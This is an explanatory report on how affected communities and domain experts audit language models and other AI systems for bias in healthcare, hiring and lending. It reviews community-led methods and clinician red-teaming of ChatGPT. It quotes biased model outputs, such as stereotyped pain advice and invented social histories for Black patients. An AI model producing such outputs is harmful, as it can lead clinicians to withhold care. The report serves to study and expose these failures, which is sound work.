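# Bias audits of language models by affected communities and domain experts in healthcare, lending and hiring

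## What a bias audit is and who can carry one out

A bias audit is a planned examination, with reported findings, of whether a system treats groups of people differently without good reason. This report covers audits of language models, which are programs, such as those behind ChatGPT, that learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text and produce new text in reply to a request. Clinics use them to draft notes and summarise records, lenders use them to read documents and answer borrowers, and employers use them to sort and score résumés. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, wrote that many American workers now apply for jobs through AI screeners. She is a former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination. Her remark covers all AI screeners, some of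 which don't use language models.

Treating groups differently is bias only when it is done without good reason. There is a medical reason for a model to suggest sickle-cell disease more often for patients of West African descent, but it would be hard to find a good reason to recommend less pain relief for those patients.

Bias can concern allocation, meaning who gets the loan, interview or referral, or representation, meaning how a system describes a group. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) credits this distinction to 2017 work by Solon Barocas and colleagues. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives a hiring example of unequal allocation, in which models can be more likely to recommend less prestigious jobs to speakers of marginalised dialects. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational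 Harms* (2025) gives an example of unequal representation, in which a model writes "nurse" for a woman and "doctor" for a man in otherwise identical passages.

*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) treats biased descriptions of people, such as a model's stereotyped use of "nurse", as harmful in themselves, even when nobody immediately loses a job, and as a frequent source of unequal allocation later. In a clinic, one can quickly lead to the other if a model's summary calls a patient "difficult" and the next doctor reads it before meeting the patient. In 2023, *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* described language systems as not typically used to allocate opportunities, but that is much less reassuring now that language models read résumés.

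### Audits, benchmarks and red teaming

An automated benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs that a program scores so that models can be compared. StereoSet, for example, contains prompts that could draw out stereotypes and measures how far a model produces them. Anyone can easily repeat the test on new models. But someone has to choose the inputs beforehand, and Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026), in *MonitrLLM*, point out that predefined tasks capture only part of everyday use, in which people bring their own constraints and decide for themselves whether an answer is usable. Benchmarks also tend to measure only the text a model produces. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* noted that researchers rarely benchmark the real-world disparities that follow from it.

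Red teaming means trying to find a model's faults by deliberately making it fail. A red team can try thousands of hostile prompts, and can have a second language model write them. This shows which failures are possible. If a tester gets a hiring assistant to disparage older applicants, the employer still doesn't know how often this happens to real applicants or whether any of them lost an interview because of it.

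An audit may use either technique, but its scope is wider. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) describes AI audits as independent evaluations of deployed systems, but treats evaluation as only one phase of the work. Auditors also have to discover which harms to look for, and afterwards press for a remedy or hold someone responsible. The team catalogued 390 audit tools and interviewed 35 practitioners. They found many tools for evaluating systems but far fewer for discovering harms, communicating results or arguing for changes. Practitioners often adapted existing tools or built their own.

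### From false résumés to counterfactual pairs

The paired-test method that auditors now use on language models dates from the 1970s, when economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the first audit studies to detect racial discrimination in housing (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014, *Auditing Algorithms*). In the in-person version, researchers send trained testers of different races, matched as closely as possible, to apply for the same home or job. However, two people never match completely, and testers who know a study's purpose can unintentionally influence its result.

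A correspondence test uses written applications instead of human testers. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They used Massachusetts birth certificates to find first names distinctive of white and of African-American babies, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each name and dropped the names that people didn't associate with the expected race. They answered most advertisements with four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly chose one from each pair to carry an African-American-sounding name. Because the names were assigned at random, only the names could account for a systematic difference in replies.

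In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, résumés with white-sounding names drew callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for African-American-sounding names. That meant about 15 applications per callback for the second group instead of 10. They estimated that a white-sounding name raised callbacks as much as about eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for African-American-sounding names, an increase that was not statistically significant.

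The economists acknowledged several limits to their study. They measured callbacks, not job offers or wages. A name only suggests race, some employers may not have noticed the name, and people with distinctive names do not represent all African Americans. The study also covered only jobs advertised in newspapers, which were just one way to find work.

When a language model takes the employer's place in an audit study, the auditor gives it a counterfactual pair, which is two inputs that are identical except for a sign of group membership, such as a name or a neighbourhood. The auditor then compares the scores or advice the model returns. This method draws on earlier audit studies in the social sciences. *FairFund-Bench* (2026), a test of how language models divide resources, cites an introduction to those studies alongside several audits of language models in hiring.

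Testing a model this way is far cheaper than testing employers and takes none of their time. It also yields more information per attempt. In the Boston and Chicago experiment, 83% of the advertisements produced no callback for anybody and so revealed no difference, whereas a model can return a score for every résumé. But the test is less realistic. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested employers making real decisions, while a name swap tests a model under one set of instructions, without the recruiter who will read its output. The doubts about names also apply to models. A model may score Emily and Lakisha alike and still score résumés differently because of a dialect, a college or a postcode that the auditor did not think to vary.

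### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Where auditors have records of real applicants, they can compare outcomes directly. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. Raghavan and Kim (2026) give the case of a process that selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants:

67 ÷ 90 = 0.74

The four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, so this process would attract attention. The rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) covers race, sex and ethnic groups, but not age or disability. The same calculation gives a ratio of 0.67 for the callback rates in Boston and Chicago.

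A model can pass a paired test and still have a poor impact ratio. For example, if a screener marks down every gap in employment, changing a woman's name to a man's doesn't affect the score. But if women who apply are more likely than men to have taken years out to raise children, a smaller share of them will get through. This is the pattern behind disparate impact, the legal term for unjustified harm to a protected group from a practice that is neutral on its face. The ratio cannot show whether the harm is unjustified, so the employer has to explain how the screen relates to the job. A challenger may respond with a less discriminatory alternative, which is a different model or practice that serves the same purpose with smaller gaps between groups.

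The four-fifths rule's official standing in the United States is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice within the federal government, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on employee selection, which contain the rule, rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The EEOC has since sent a proposal to withdraw the guidelines to the White House for review, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) predicts that employers will still face liability for disparate impact without the guidelines. Auditors can still calculate the ratio, but federal officials may give less weight to a result below 0.8 than they once did.

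### Who carries out an audit

How much an auditor can see depends largely on their relationship to the system's developer. The developer's own staff can examine training data, hidden instructions and records of use, but Ojewale and colleagues warn that such internal audits may produce false assurances, a result known as "audit washing". An external audit is done by people who do not work for the system's developer or the organisation using it. Journalists, academics and campaigners who audit a system without being invited can choose their own question and publish the answer, but they often see only the system's outputs. A consultant hired by a company, for instance to meet New York City's audit law for hiring tools, fits the definition of an external auditor only loosely, because the consultant may get some of the same access as internal staff but has a reason to keep the client happy.

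Auditors also differ in what they know. A statistician can work out how many counterfactual pairs a test needs to distinguish a small gap from chance. A domain expert has professional knowledge of the field where the model is used. For example, a clinician can tell which omission from a summary would change a treatment, and a fair-lending lawyer can recognise a harmless-looking question that stands in for race. Lived experience can give people a reason to look for errors that others miss. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes a product team that spent many months removing gender and racial bias from an image-captioning system, then learned after release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". A person needs no statistical training to see that error, but someone who attends a mosque or synagogue has more reason to check for it. One person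 may have several kinds of knowledge, as a Black physician or a disabled recruiter does.

Outside auditing of algorithms began with researchers. In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues proposed using audit studies to examine internet platforms. They recognised that economists had used such studies to estimate discrimination across many employers, without focusing on any one of them, whereas an audit of a search engine would target a single company that could take legal action. They argued that reading the code would rarely be enough, because an algorithm may behave harmfully only on particular data. They outlined five designs: inspecting disclosed code, surveying users, sending automated queries, creating false accounts, and recruiting many people as testers. They favoured the last, partly because automated testing risked breaking US computer-misuse law. Researchers would still set the testers' tasks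 and interpret the results.

Meanwhile, ordinary users had begun to investigate algorithms themselves. Shen and colleagues named this everyday algorithm auditing, in which people detect, interrogate and make sense of harmful behaviour in systems they already use. In their best-known case, Twitter users noticed that the site's image-cropping algorithm tended to keep white faces in view and cut Black ones out. They tried it on their own pictures and posted evidence for and against the pattern. Twitter said it had tested the algorithm for bias before using it, but users had applied it in ways the company's testers did not foresee.

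Efforts like this depend on someone noticing a problem and others joining in. In *End-User Audits* (2022), Lam, Gordon and colleagues tried to give non-technical people a way to examine a whole system. Their tool, IndieLabel, worked on Perspective API, a model that scores online comments for toxicity and does not hold conversations. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes the steps. A participant rates about 20 comments, and the tool uses those ratings to predict how they would judge a much larger set. It then shows where Perspective API's scores differ from that person's view, and the participant picks out examples and writes a report for the developer. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour. The 17 participants found problems that experts had already reported and others besides, including veiled hate that the model missed and reclaimed slurs that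 it flagged too readily. Seventeen people are too few to show how often such audits would succeed, but the comparison with experts was fair because experts had already examined the same model.

Later projects have applied the idea to newer systems. Deng et al. (2025) built WeAudit to help users produce findings that developers can act on. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a project with educators in Hawaiʻi, found that earlier work had focused mostly on expanding the role of individual users and less on tools for particular communities. In the *MonitrLLM* pilot, 26 college students reported on their own conversations with ChatGPT. Their average satisfaction score was 4.19 out of 5, yet they reported that ChatGPT failed at the task in 23.1% of the conversations. None of these results comes from a clinic, a bank or a hiring office.

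That gap matters because the people in these studies could see what the system produced, while a rejected job applicant usually sees only one letter. An affected community is a group whose members are subject to a system's outputs or decisions, whether or not they use the system themselves. In hiring and lending, most of them do not use it. In a community-led audit, members of the community therefore need to choose the questions, judge the outputs and share control of the findings. Inviting users to report problems is not enough. IndieLabel's participants chose topics and judged outputs, but a developer who received their reports could ignore them.

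People hold four competing views on who should audit language models and how. Some want affected communities to lead, since they know of harms that nobody else thinks to test for. Others would rely on domain experts, who can tell a harmful difference from a justified one. A third group favours automated tests, arguing that only a program can cover enough cases to measure small gaps and repeat the tests whenever a model changes. A fourth, more sceptical group thinks audits of any kind change little unless affected people control them. They disagree about whether human auditors find bias that automated tests miss, whose judgement counts when auditors disagree, whether passing a required audit shows that a hiring tool is fair, how much access an auditor needs, and whether findings lead to less biased systems.

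## The case for audits led by affected communities

To test a model for bias, an auditor must first decide which harms to look for, which inputs to try and which answers to accept. An auditor whom the system has never affected has to guess at all of this. Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum argue in *Community-led AI Audits* that audits often cover only the hypotheses their auditors think to test, so the people a system affects should help lead them. The three authors belong to Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms from outside.

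Researchers had already shown that facial recognition software was biased against women and people of colour. But while auditing its use in insurance, Eticas found that nobody had tested it on people with visible disabilities, according to Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* (2023). Eticas then worked with people with Down syndrome to examine Azul, a Zurich Insurance Group system in Spain that estimates a customer's age, body mass index and smoking status from a webcam image and uses these estimates to price life insurance. Anyone with Down syndrome in the family might have asked, on first seeing the product, whether it worked for people with the condition.

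Judging an answer can take the same kind of knowledge. In *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, the project with educators in Hawaiʻi, researchers asked ChatGPT about Captain James Cook's relationship with the islands. It replied that the islanders welcomed Cook at first, that tensions grew, and that he died there in 1779. It left out his attempt to kidnap the ruling chief of the island of Hawaiʻi, and the venereal disease and tuberculosis that his crew brought, which killed thousands of Native Hawaiians. A teacher who knows the history can spot these omissions, which a program that checks for false statements might well miss.

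Another argument for community-led audits is legitimacy, and it would hold even if community members never found anything that experts miss. *Beyond Bias Detection*, a study of non-experts as auditors of public-sector AI, argues that citizens bring their own expectations of fairness to these systems and that involving them can make governing institutions more legitimate. On this view, people assessed by a system should have a say in what counts as a fair assessment.

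Galdon-Clavell and colleagues object that end-user audits, and the bounties some companies pay for reports of bias, leave individuals to investigate a system and build a case without the necessary technical knowledge. They propose a partnership in which auditors bring technical skill and a community brings its experience, its contacts and its own aims.

### From a complaint to a published finding

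Eticas has written the most detailed instructions for such a partnership. Its 2026 guide to community-led audits builds on its 2023 guide. According to Eticas Foundation's *Latest News*, the new guide covers six real cases in four countries over nearly a decade. The method has six steps for planning the audit and three for carrying it out, though Eticas allows auditors to reorder or skip steps.

The first step is to choose a system. An auditor may start the process after following reports of a faulty system, or a community group may ask for help. Eticas Foundation's *Community-led AI Audits*, a short version of the method, lists discrimination by hiring algorithms and unfair refusals of loans among the complaints a community might bring. Suppose that members of a disability association compare experiences and find that one large employer rejects them within minutes. They suspect the cause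 is a language model that scores résumés.

The auditor then makes a preliminary check of whether an audit is possible. The audit can continue if any part of the system is open to view, if public records describe it, if the auditor can reach the affected people, or if anyone can observe the system's inputs or outputs. The association has no access to the screener, but it can reach the applicants, who have their résumés and rejection letters.

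The association then researches the setting and maps everyone involved, from the human resources officer who uses the screener to the applicants it scores. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues suggest mapping who has power over whom as well. For instance, if the employer bought the screener from another company, the association needs to know which of the two could change it.

Recruiting participants takes trust that an outside auditor usually doesn't have. For Azul, Eticas found people willing to donate their data through Cedown Jerez, which has supported people with Down syndrome for years. For an audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of gender-based violence, Eticas reached women through the Ana Bella Foundation. The audit practitioners whom Ojewale and colleagues interviewed for their survey of audit tools also called for participants to be paid fairly, partly to avoid using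 people as tokens.

The partners then list the harms that people have experienced and turn each into something they can measure. "They reject us unfairly" is too vague to test, so they might restate it as "The screener gives a résumé a lower score when it mentions volunteering for a disability charity than when it mentions volunteering for another charity", which they can test with a counterfactual pair. Sometimes the measurement depends on facts that only the community has. Eticas wanted to know whether ride-hailing platforms such as Uber and Bolt charge more, or give worse service, in Roma neighbourhoods in Spain. Official records of where Roma people live are poor, since many settlements are informal and many residents avoid government censuses. Fundación Secretariado Gitano, which has worked with Roma communities for years, supplied its own map of the settlements. That audit was still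 in progress in January 2025.

To gather evidence, the partners choose among seven methods. Women in AI's *Empowering Communities to Audit AI* (2025) presents them as adaptable to many kinds of system and the process as a whole as one that needs no insider access, although one method, the code audit, does depend on seeing inside. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues rank them from the most community participation to the least:

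| Method | How auditors collect evidence | What community members do |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental user test | Real users follow a script under set conditions | Help design the experiment and carry it out |
| Crowdsourcing | Users donate records of their ordinary use | Supply the data |
| Ethnography | Researchers observe and interview people | Show how the system affects their lives |
| Comparative output | Auditors compare predictions with what really happened, or one system with another | Supply records where official ones are missing |
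| Sock puppets | Auditors create false users with chosen traits | Advise, or help design the false users |
| Scraping | Auditors send repeated queries and save the results | Advise and observe |
| Code audit | Auditors read the code and training data, if they can get them | Advise and observe |

The ranking is a problem for anyone who wants communities to lead, because auditors can most easily run thousands of counterfactual pairs by scraping or using fake users, and the community mostly advises in those methods. That advice can still determine what the test finds, since members of the disability association would know which charities, schools and employment gaps might reveal a disability.

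When a company will not share its records, people can sometimes request their own. Article 15 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to a copy of the personal data an organisation processes about them. If a few hundred rejected applicants pooled the replies to their requests, they might have a dataset that the employer would not publish. Auditors can also use substitute data. Eticas could not obtain the database of intimate partner violence it wanted for the VioGén audit, so it used a public record of homicide victims, which included some victims of partner violence.

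In the analysis, the community leads on questions about its own experience, while the auditor explains the technical parts clearly enough for members to take part. The Eticas audit of RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, combined interviews with a statistical test on substitute data. Iridia, a group that defends prisoners' rights, identified whom to interview, won their trust and conducted the interviews, which revealed problems that auditors could not have found from the scores alone. The prisoners whom the system scored were the people least aware that it existed. Prison staff, who entered the information, said they did not know how the system worked and did not feel able to contradict its estimates.

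The last step is to publish findings and recommend changes, and Eticas advises the partners to plan for what follows. Before they design the audit, they should decide what they want from it, such as a lawsuit, a campaign or a new policy, since each needs different evidence. They also need written consent from participants and have to remove details that could identify anyone, which is hard in a small community. In a testimonial on the Eticas Foundation website, the Ana Bella Foundation says its work with Eticas contributed to an updated system, VioGén 2, though a partner's praise on the auditor's own site is weak evidence.

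According to Eticas's 2023 guide, audits by outsiders can identify instances of bias and help regulators and the public ask better questions. The guide does not treat these audits as conclusive, because outside auditors see so little of a system.

### Patients, teachers and parents as auditors

A British project, Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies (PHAWM), has tested how far people without technical training can get through these steps. The University of Glasgow leads the project, which began in May 2024 with £3.5 million of funding. It involves more than 30 researchers at seven universities and 28 partner organisations, including Public Health Scotland.

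The University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026) describes workshops run for a paper presented at CHI 2026, a large conference on human-computer interaction. In the workshops, 17 patient representatives, teachers and parents with no expertise in AI audited two systems. NHS Scotland uses the first, Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission (SPARRA), to predict which patients are likely to need hospital treatment in the next year. The second, the School Attachment Monitor, is a prototype that analyses recordings of children aged five to nine to help psychologists and psychiatrists understand the children's bonds with their caregivers. Both are prediction models rather than language models, and SPARRA's output is a score.

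Di Campli San Vito, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence is Safe and Trustworthy*, described the SPARRA workshops. The researchers advertised through posters, social media and the mailing lists of community organisations. They chose 12 people, aged 20 to 74, from the 96 who came forward, giving priority to under-represented and marginalised groups. Participants were paid £40 for each two-hour session. In the first workshop, they worked out whom SPARRA's scores would affect and whether the effects would be good or bad. The facilitators condensed the negative effects into seven harms. In the second, participants rated each harm for likelihood and impact and tried to devise measures to address the most serious. In the third, they sketched the screens of an auditing tool.

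Participants identified harms fairly easily, though not always precisely. Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI*, report that across the two systems, participants raised impacts missing from current lists of AI risks and harms. Fringi added that developers seemed not to have considered some of the problems. This is good evidence that a standard checklist would have missed some potential harms, though measurement would still be needed to show whether either system causes them.

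Participants struggled with measurement. The SPARRA group thought the most important harm was that patients with little access to resources might receive inaccurate scores and therefore late diagnoses. They assumed that these patients' health records contain less information for the model to use. To test for this harm, they proposed identifying these patients by income or employment status and comparing their average SPARRA score with everyone else's. But SPARRA does not use income or employment status, and the data behind it include neither.

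A second weakness of the proposed comparison is that two groups can have equal average scores even when the scores are less accurate for one of them. If 20% of patients with low access and 10% of other patients will need emergency admission, a model that gives both groups an average risk of 10% passes, even though it has underestimated the first group's risk by half. A better test would compare predictions with actual admissions within each group, as in Eticas's comparative output method. Even this test would miss people who needed a hospital and never reached one. A statistician would quickly spot the difference in accuracy, but a patient who has struggled to get an appointment may be quicker to notice that admissions data leaves these people out.

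Participants did better when they had step-by-step prompts and examples of measures that others had used. They also changed the researchers' idea of what an audit should record. The researchers had concentrated on risks and harms, but participants wanted to include benefits too. They found "pass" and "fail" too narrow for some effects and asked for a third option.

The team has since turned its designs into a free tool, which the University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026) announced in February. An audit with the tool has four stages. First, an instigator, usually the organisation that runs or plans to buy the system, describes the system in plain language. The instigator then invites users and people whom the system's decisions will affect. With guidance, each participant identifies good and bad impacts, creates measures for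 them, and passes or fails the system against their own criteria. Finally, the instigator collects the results and may draw up an action plan.

The tool covers most of the steps in Eticas's method, but it divides power differently. A hospital that starts an audit chooses the system, invites the participants and decides what to do with their findings. Patients only choose many of the questions and judge the answers, so the audit is participatory rather than community-led. A patients' group could download the tool and start an audit itself, but it would need to learn enough about the system to complete the first stage.

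### Tools for auditing generative AI

Auditing a language model differs from auditing SPARRA. People can read and judge the model's text without a statistical measure, but there is far more output and it varies with every request. Several projects have built tools for auditing language models, or image generators, which pose a similar problem.

WeAudit, a tool by Deng and colleagues, guides users through investigating a possible bias, discussing it with others and reporting it. In *WeAudit* (2025), 45 people used the tool for three weeks on Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from written descriptions, and the team also consulted 10 industry practitioners. One user's bad result may be a fluke, and the discussion stage lets other users try to reproduce it. Bias in a picture is often visible at a glance, but a clinical summary that plays down one patient's pain may look reasonable until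 someone compares it with another patient's.

MonitrLLM, a browser extension, collects evidence from ordinary use by letting people submit a ChatGPT conversation along with what they wanted from it, how it went and a satisfaction score from 1 to 5. In the two-week pilot, 26 students filed 206 reports, of which Ojewale and colleagues could analyse 194. The researchers counted a conversation as a failure only when the student's own note or rating indicated that it had not met their goal. Students could therefore be highly satisfied on average and still report failure in nearly a quarter of conversations. One student sent 16 follow-up messages and gave the conversation a 4, but noted that about 10% of what ChatGPT wrote was inaccurate, a problem that neither the rating nor the transcript would have revealed.

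In the pilot, students reported failure in 30.0% of conversations with follow-up messages, compared with 12.0% of those with a single exchange. They were often following up to repair a misunderstanding, so a long conversation may not be a sign of interest.

The researchers did not compare groups of students, so this was not a bias audit, but a community could adapt it into one. The code is public, and anyone can change the questions on the form. For example, a group of patients with limited English might record whether a health chatbot understood them and compare how often it failed with them and with other patients. But the method works only for people who have the transcript, which rejected job applicants do not.

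The Hawaiʻi project explored what a tool would look like if a community designed it from the start. In four workshops, 22 public school educators on Oʻahu discussed how they used generative AI and the misrepresentations they had seen. State schools there have been required to teach Hawaiian culture and language since 1987 and are now adopting AI quickly, so an answer like the one about Cook can easily reach a classroom. The educators wanted tools that would identify the sources behind an answer, show whether it presented a Western account or Native Hawaiian experience, and flag problems.

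General auditing tools already offer versions of these features, but the educators meant something different by them. An ordinary citation gives the page a claim came from, while the educators wanted to trace the genealogy of the knowledge in that source, because genealogy is central to Hawaiian cultural practice. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* concludes that auditing should be a community process rather than a task for isolated users, and that outsiders should not assume one standard of good evidence. The workshops produced only designs, so it is not yet known whether tools built from them would catch more misrepresentation than existing ones.

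*Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes the project that comes closest to combining community control with a healthcare topic. In a 90-minute workshop at a research conference, 16 queer participants examined four types of system. The organisers belonged to Queer in AI, so a community organisation chose the cases, led the discussion and published the results. Four participants considered a mental health chatbot for queer young people, trained on transcripts of therapy sessions. They worried that the transcripts would reproduce a history of treating queer identity as an illness, and that a chatbot built to please would reassure users whom a good therapist would challenge. They also recognised that the chatbot might do more good than harm for someone with no safe access to a therapist. An audit that looked only for faults would have missed this possible benefit,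 as the PHAWM participants had feared.

However, the chatbot was a written scenario rather than a real product. The group had 30 minutes for its analysis and produced informed predictions of harm that others could now check. The organisers acknowledge that they ran no technical audit of the same systems for comparison, so they cannot show that their method finds harms that technical audits miss.

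### Who takes part

None of these groups is a representative sample of the people a system affects. The participants in *Queering the Audits* were AI conference attendees with technical backgrounds, and the organisers did not collect their demographic information. MonitrLLM's students came from one university in the northeastern United States. The Hawaiʻi researchers expect that their specific findings may not apply elsewhere, and their participants were teachers, not the pupils who would learn from the answers. PHAWM recruited most carefully, but its 12 SPARRA participants came from 96 people with the time and interest to volunteer.

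An audit needs only one person who has noticed a harm to discover it, and a deliberately varied group will probably notice more harms than a representative group of the same size. The number of participants and their backgrounds matter much more when they rank harms or decide what is acceptable. Only 10 people returned for the workshop that ranked SPARRA's harms. One harm ranked clearly highest, but the ratings were all fairly close, and a different 10 people might have ordered the rest differently. Members of a group also may not object to a stereotype of it, and participants' experience doesn't give them the authority to speak for everyone who shares it.

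A larger gap is that none of these audits examined a deployed language model in healthcare, lending or hiring, and published community-led audits that did are very hard to find. SPARRA is a real healthcare system but not a language model, and Azul prices insurance from faces. ChatGPT is a deployed language model, but the students and teachers used it for education and everyday tasks. The same is true of the year-long project in *Combatting AI Hype with Participatory Audits*, in which more than 150 students in four urban classrooms audited widely used AI tools. The claim that communities would find bias in a clinic's note-writer or an employer's résumé screener is therefore an inference from what they have found elsewhere.

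This may be partly because anyone can open ChatGPT and try a question, but a patient cannot run test cases through a hospital's software, and a borrower cannot see the summary that a lender's model wrote. The RisCanvi interviews suggest an earlier obstacle. If prisoners did not know that a system was scoring them, applicants and borrowers may not know that a language model has read their files, and then they have no reason to make the complaint that would start an audit.

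## The case for audits by domain experts

The main argument for audits by domain experts is that they know their fields. They can recognize some biased answers that look reasonable to anyone else, and when a model plainly treats two groups differently, it may take an expert to judge whether there is a good reason. Clinicians and recruiters who use a language model also know that it is being used and can read its output, unlike many patients and job applicants.

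*Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (Akhras, Antaki and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2024 test of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship model. The researchers asked whether to refer patients over 85 with cancer pain to a palliative care specialist, "considering pain is a natural process with aging". GPT-4o correctly recommended the referral but agreed that pain can be a natural part of ageing, which is untrue. All three palliative care physicians who graded the answer found it biased. The researchers also asked about giving opioids to two dying patients in severe pain, one white and one Hispanic. GPT-4o said yes to both, so a program that compared only the recommendations would have found no difference. But for the Hispanic patient it added advice about cultural factors and fears of addiction. All three physicians saw a stereotype in this advice, and two worried that it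 could lead a doctor to withhold the drug.

Auditors can also make the opposite mistake of calling every difference bias. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded a model for ignoring group differences. For their own benchmark, a team member with legal training drew questions from US case law. In one, the correct answer is that a synagogue hiring an executive director to plan its policies may restrict the search to Reform Jews. In another, a clothing shop that bans headwear at work may refuse to let an interviewee wear a baseball cap, but the law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for religious practice, such as wearing a hijab. An auditor who didn't know the law could easily mark the right answers as discrimination. Lending audits need similar knowledge, which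 is one reason a civil rights law firm served as outside monitor of the lender Upstart, although Upstart's credit model was not a language model.

A detail in a patient's record, such as race, can be useful or harmful depending on how a model uses it. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* explains that race can help to reveal environmental exposure or past exclusion from care, but that it is an error to treat race as a stable biological variable without justification. An auditor needs medical knowledge to tell whether a model has used race in the first way or made this error.

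### The Stanford red-teaming event

Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025), in *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, describe one of the first large expert audits of a language model in healthcare. They gathered 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals to look for faults in ChatGPT. Each team had at least one physician and one computer scientist or engineer. The clinicians supplied cases from their experience, and the technical participants knew how to word requests to test a model's limits. The organisers also provided invented patient notes so teams could ask about complicated cases without writing them first.

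Participants had to ask for things a clinician might want, such as a treatment plan, a billing code or a summary of a note. They could make the requests difficult, but they could not tell the model to act as a racist doctor. They sorted inappropriate responses into four categories: threats to safety, breaches of privacy, factual errors (including hallucinations, or invented facts) and bias. Bias covered both open stereotypes and less direct signs, such as warning doctors to protect themselves against lawsuits only when the patient was not white.

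The researchers then ran every prompt through three versions of ChatGPT from late 2023. Six medical students reviewed the responses again. Two read each response, and a third settled disagreements. The reviewers marked the offending words and wrote comments. In September 2024 the team repeated the test on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released after the event.

The 376 prompts produced 1,504 responses across the four versions, and the reviewers judged 303 of them (20.1%) inappropriate. They found bias in 101, a third of the inappropriate responses and about 7% of the total. GPT-4o, the newest model, gave inappropriate responses to 20.4% of the prompts and biased responses to 29 of them, compared with 16.5% and 20 for GPT-4. The older GPT-3.5 did worst overall, at 25.8% inappropriate, but it responded appropriately to 81 prompts that at least one newer version answered inappropriately. All of these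 models have since been retired, but the results still give a hospital good reason to repeat an audit after an update.

Some of the biased responses sounded like careful medical advice. When a doctor asked GPT-3.5 how severe a patient's pain should be before considering opioids, it advised taking into account that the patient was a 64-year-old Black man, because some populations may respond differently to pain and opioids. In one case where participants changed only the patient's race, the plan for a White patient after a fall included pain management, but the plan for a Black patient did not. The models also tended to warn against race-based corrections in kidney tests when asked about them directly, but not when asked for a calculation with the old equation. A tester has to know that the equation exists, and how a busy doctor would ask for it, to think of the second request.

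The evidence on pain has since changed. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 newer models on pain cases, including 50 written by clinicians, and varied only the patient's race and sex. None of the 1,386 main comparisons showed a difference after correction for the number of tests, although the estimates for opioid decisions were less precise than those for pain ratings. The models had to reply in a fixed format, so the test could not detect a change in tone or an unwanted remark about race.

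Newer models can still respond to race. In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten model configurations on descriptions of patients with identical symptoms. When the symptoms clearly indicated anorexia, nearly every diagnosis was anorexia. When the symptoms were ambiguous, the odds of a depression diagnosis were about six times as high for Black patients as for White patients. The experiment shows that the race label changed the diagnosis, but it doesn't explain why.

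### An invented social history

One of the Stanford cases shows what a free-text audit can find. A participant writing as a clinician asked GPT-4 to draft a note for a 23-year-old woman who had just moved from China and had trouble breathing and concerns about her weight. GPT-4 left some details blank. When asked to fill them in, it described the patient as a computer programmer with a sedentary lifestyle who lived with a cousin.

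A reviewer compared the model's responses to similar requests. In the responses, a White patient had a supportive husband and two children, taught at a middle school and enjoyed gardening. A Black patient was divorced, lived alone, had strained relationships with his family and had loved playing basketball. The model had been asked only for a history of present illness, the part of a note that describes the current complaint, so it had no reason to mention family or hobbies.

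Anyone might recognise the basketball stereotype, but a clinician also knows that the passage doesn't belong there and what it could do if it stayed. Doctors use a patient's social history to judge, for example, whether someone at home can help after an operation, so an invented husband could hide a need for support. Such errors can also spread when staff copy old notes into new ones. Chang and colleagues cite a study that attributed 2.6% of diagnostic errors at two large urban medical centres to copying and pasting.

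A multiple-choice test cannot reveal this bias because it fixes the possible answers in advance. A model passes if it picks the same diagnosis for every patient, even though the stereotypes would appear in sentences that nobody requested. An automated test of free text could catch them, but only if somebody first thought to compare the patients' jobs and families.

Once a clinician has noticed the pattern, a program could generate a thousand notes for each group and count the invented jobs, marriages and hobbies. This would be worth doing because a handful of notes cannot show how often the model invents such details. *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models* (2024) gives a rough figure for GPT-3.5, which introduced bias when restating patient information in 16 of 200 reports. In one example, it added a safari trip in South Africa to reports on Black male patients.

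### Clinician-written cases with automated variation

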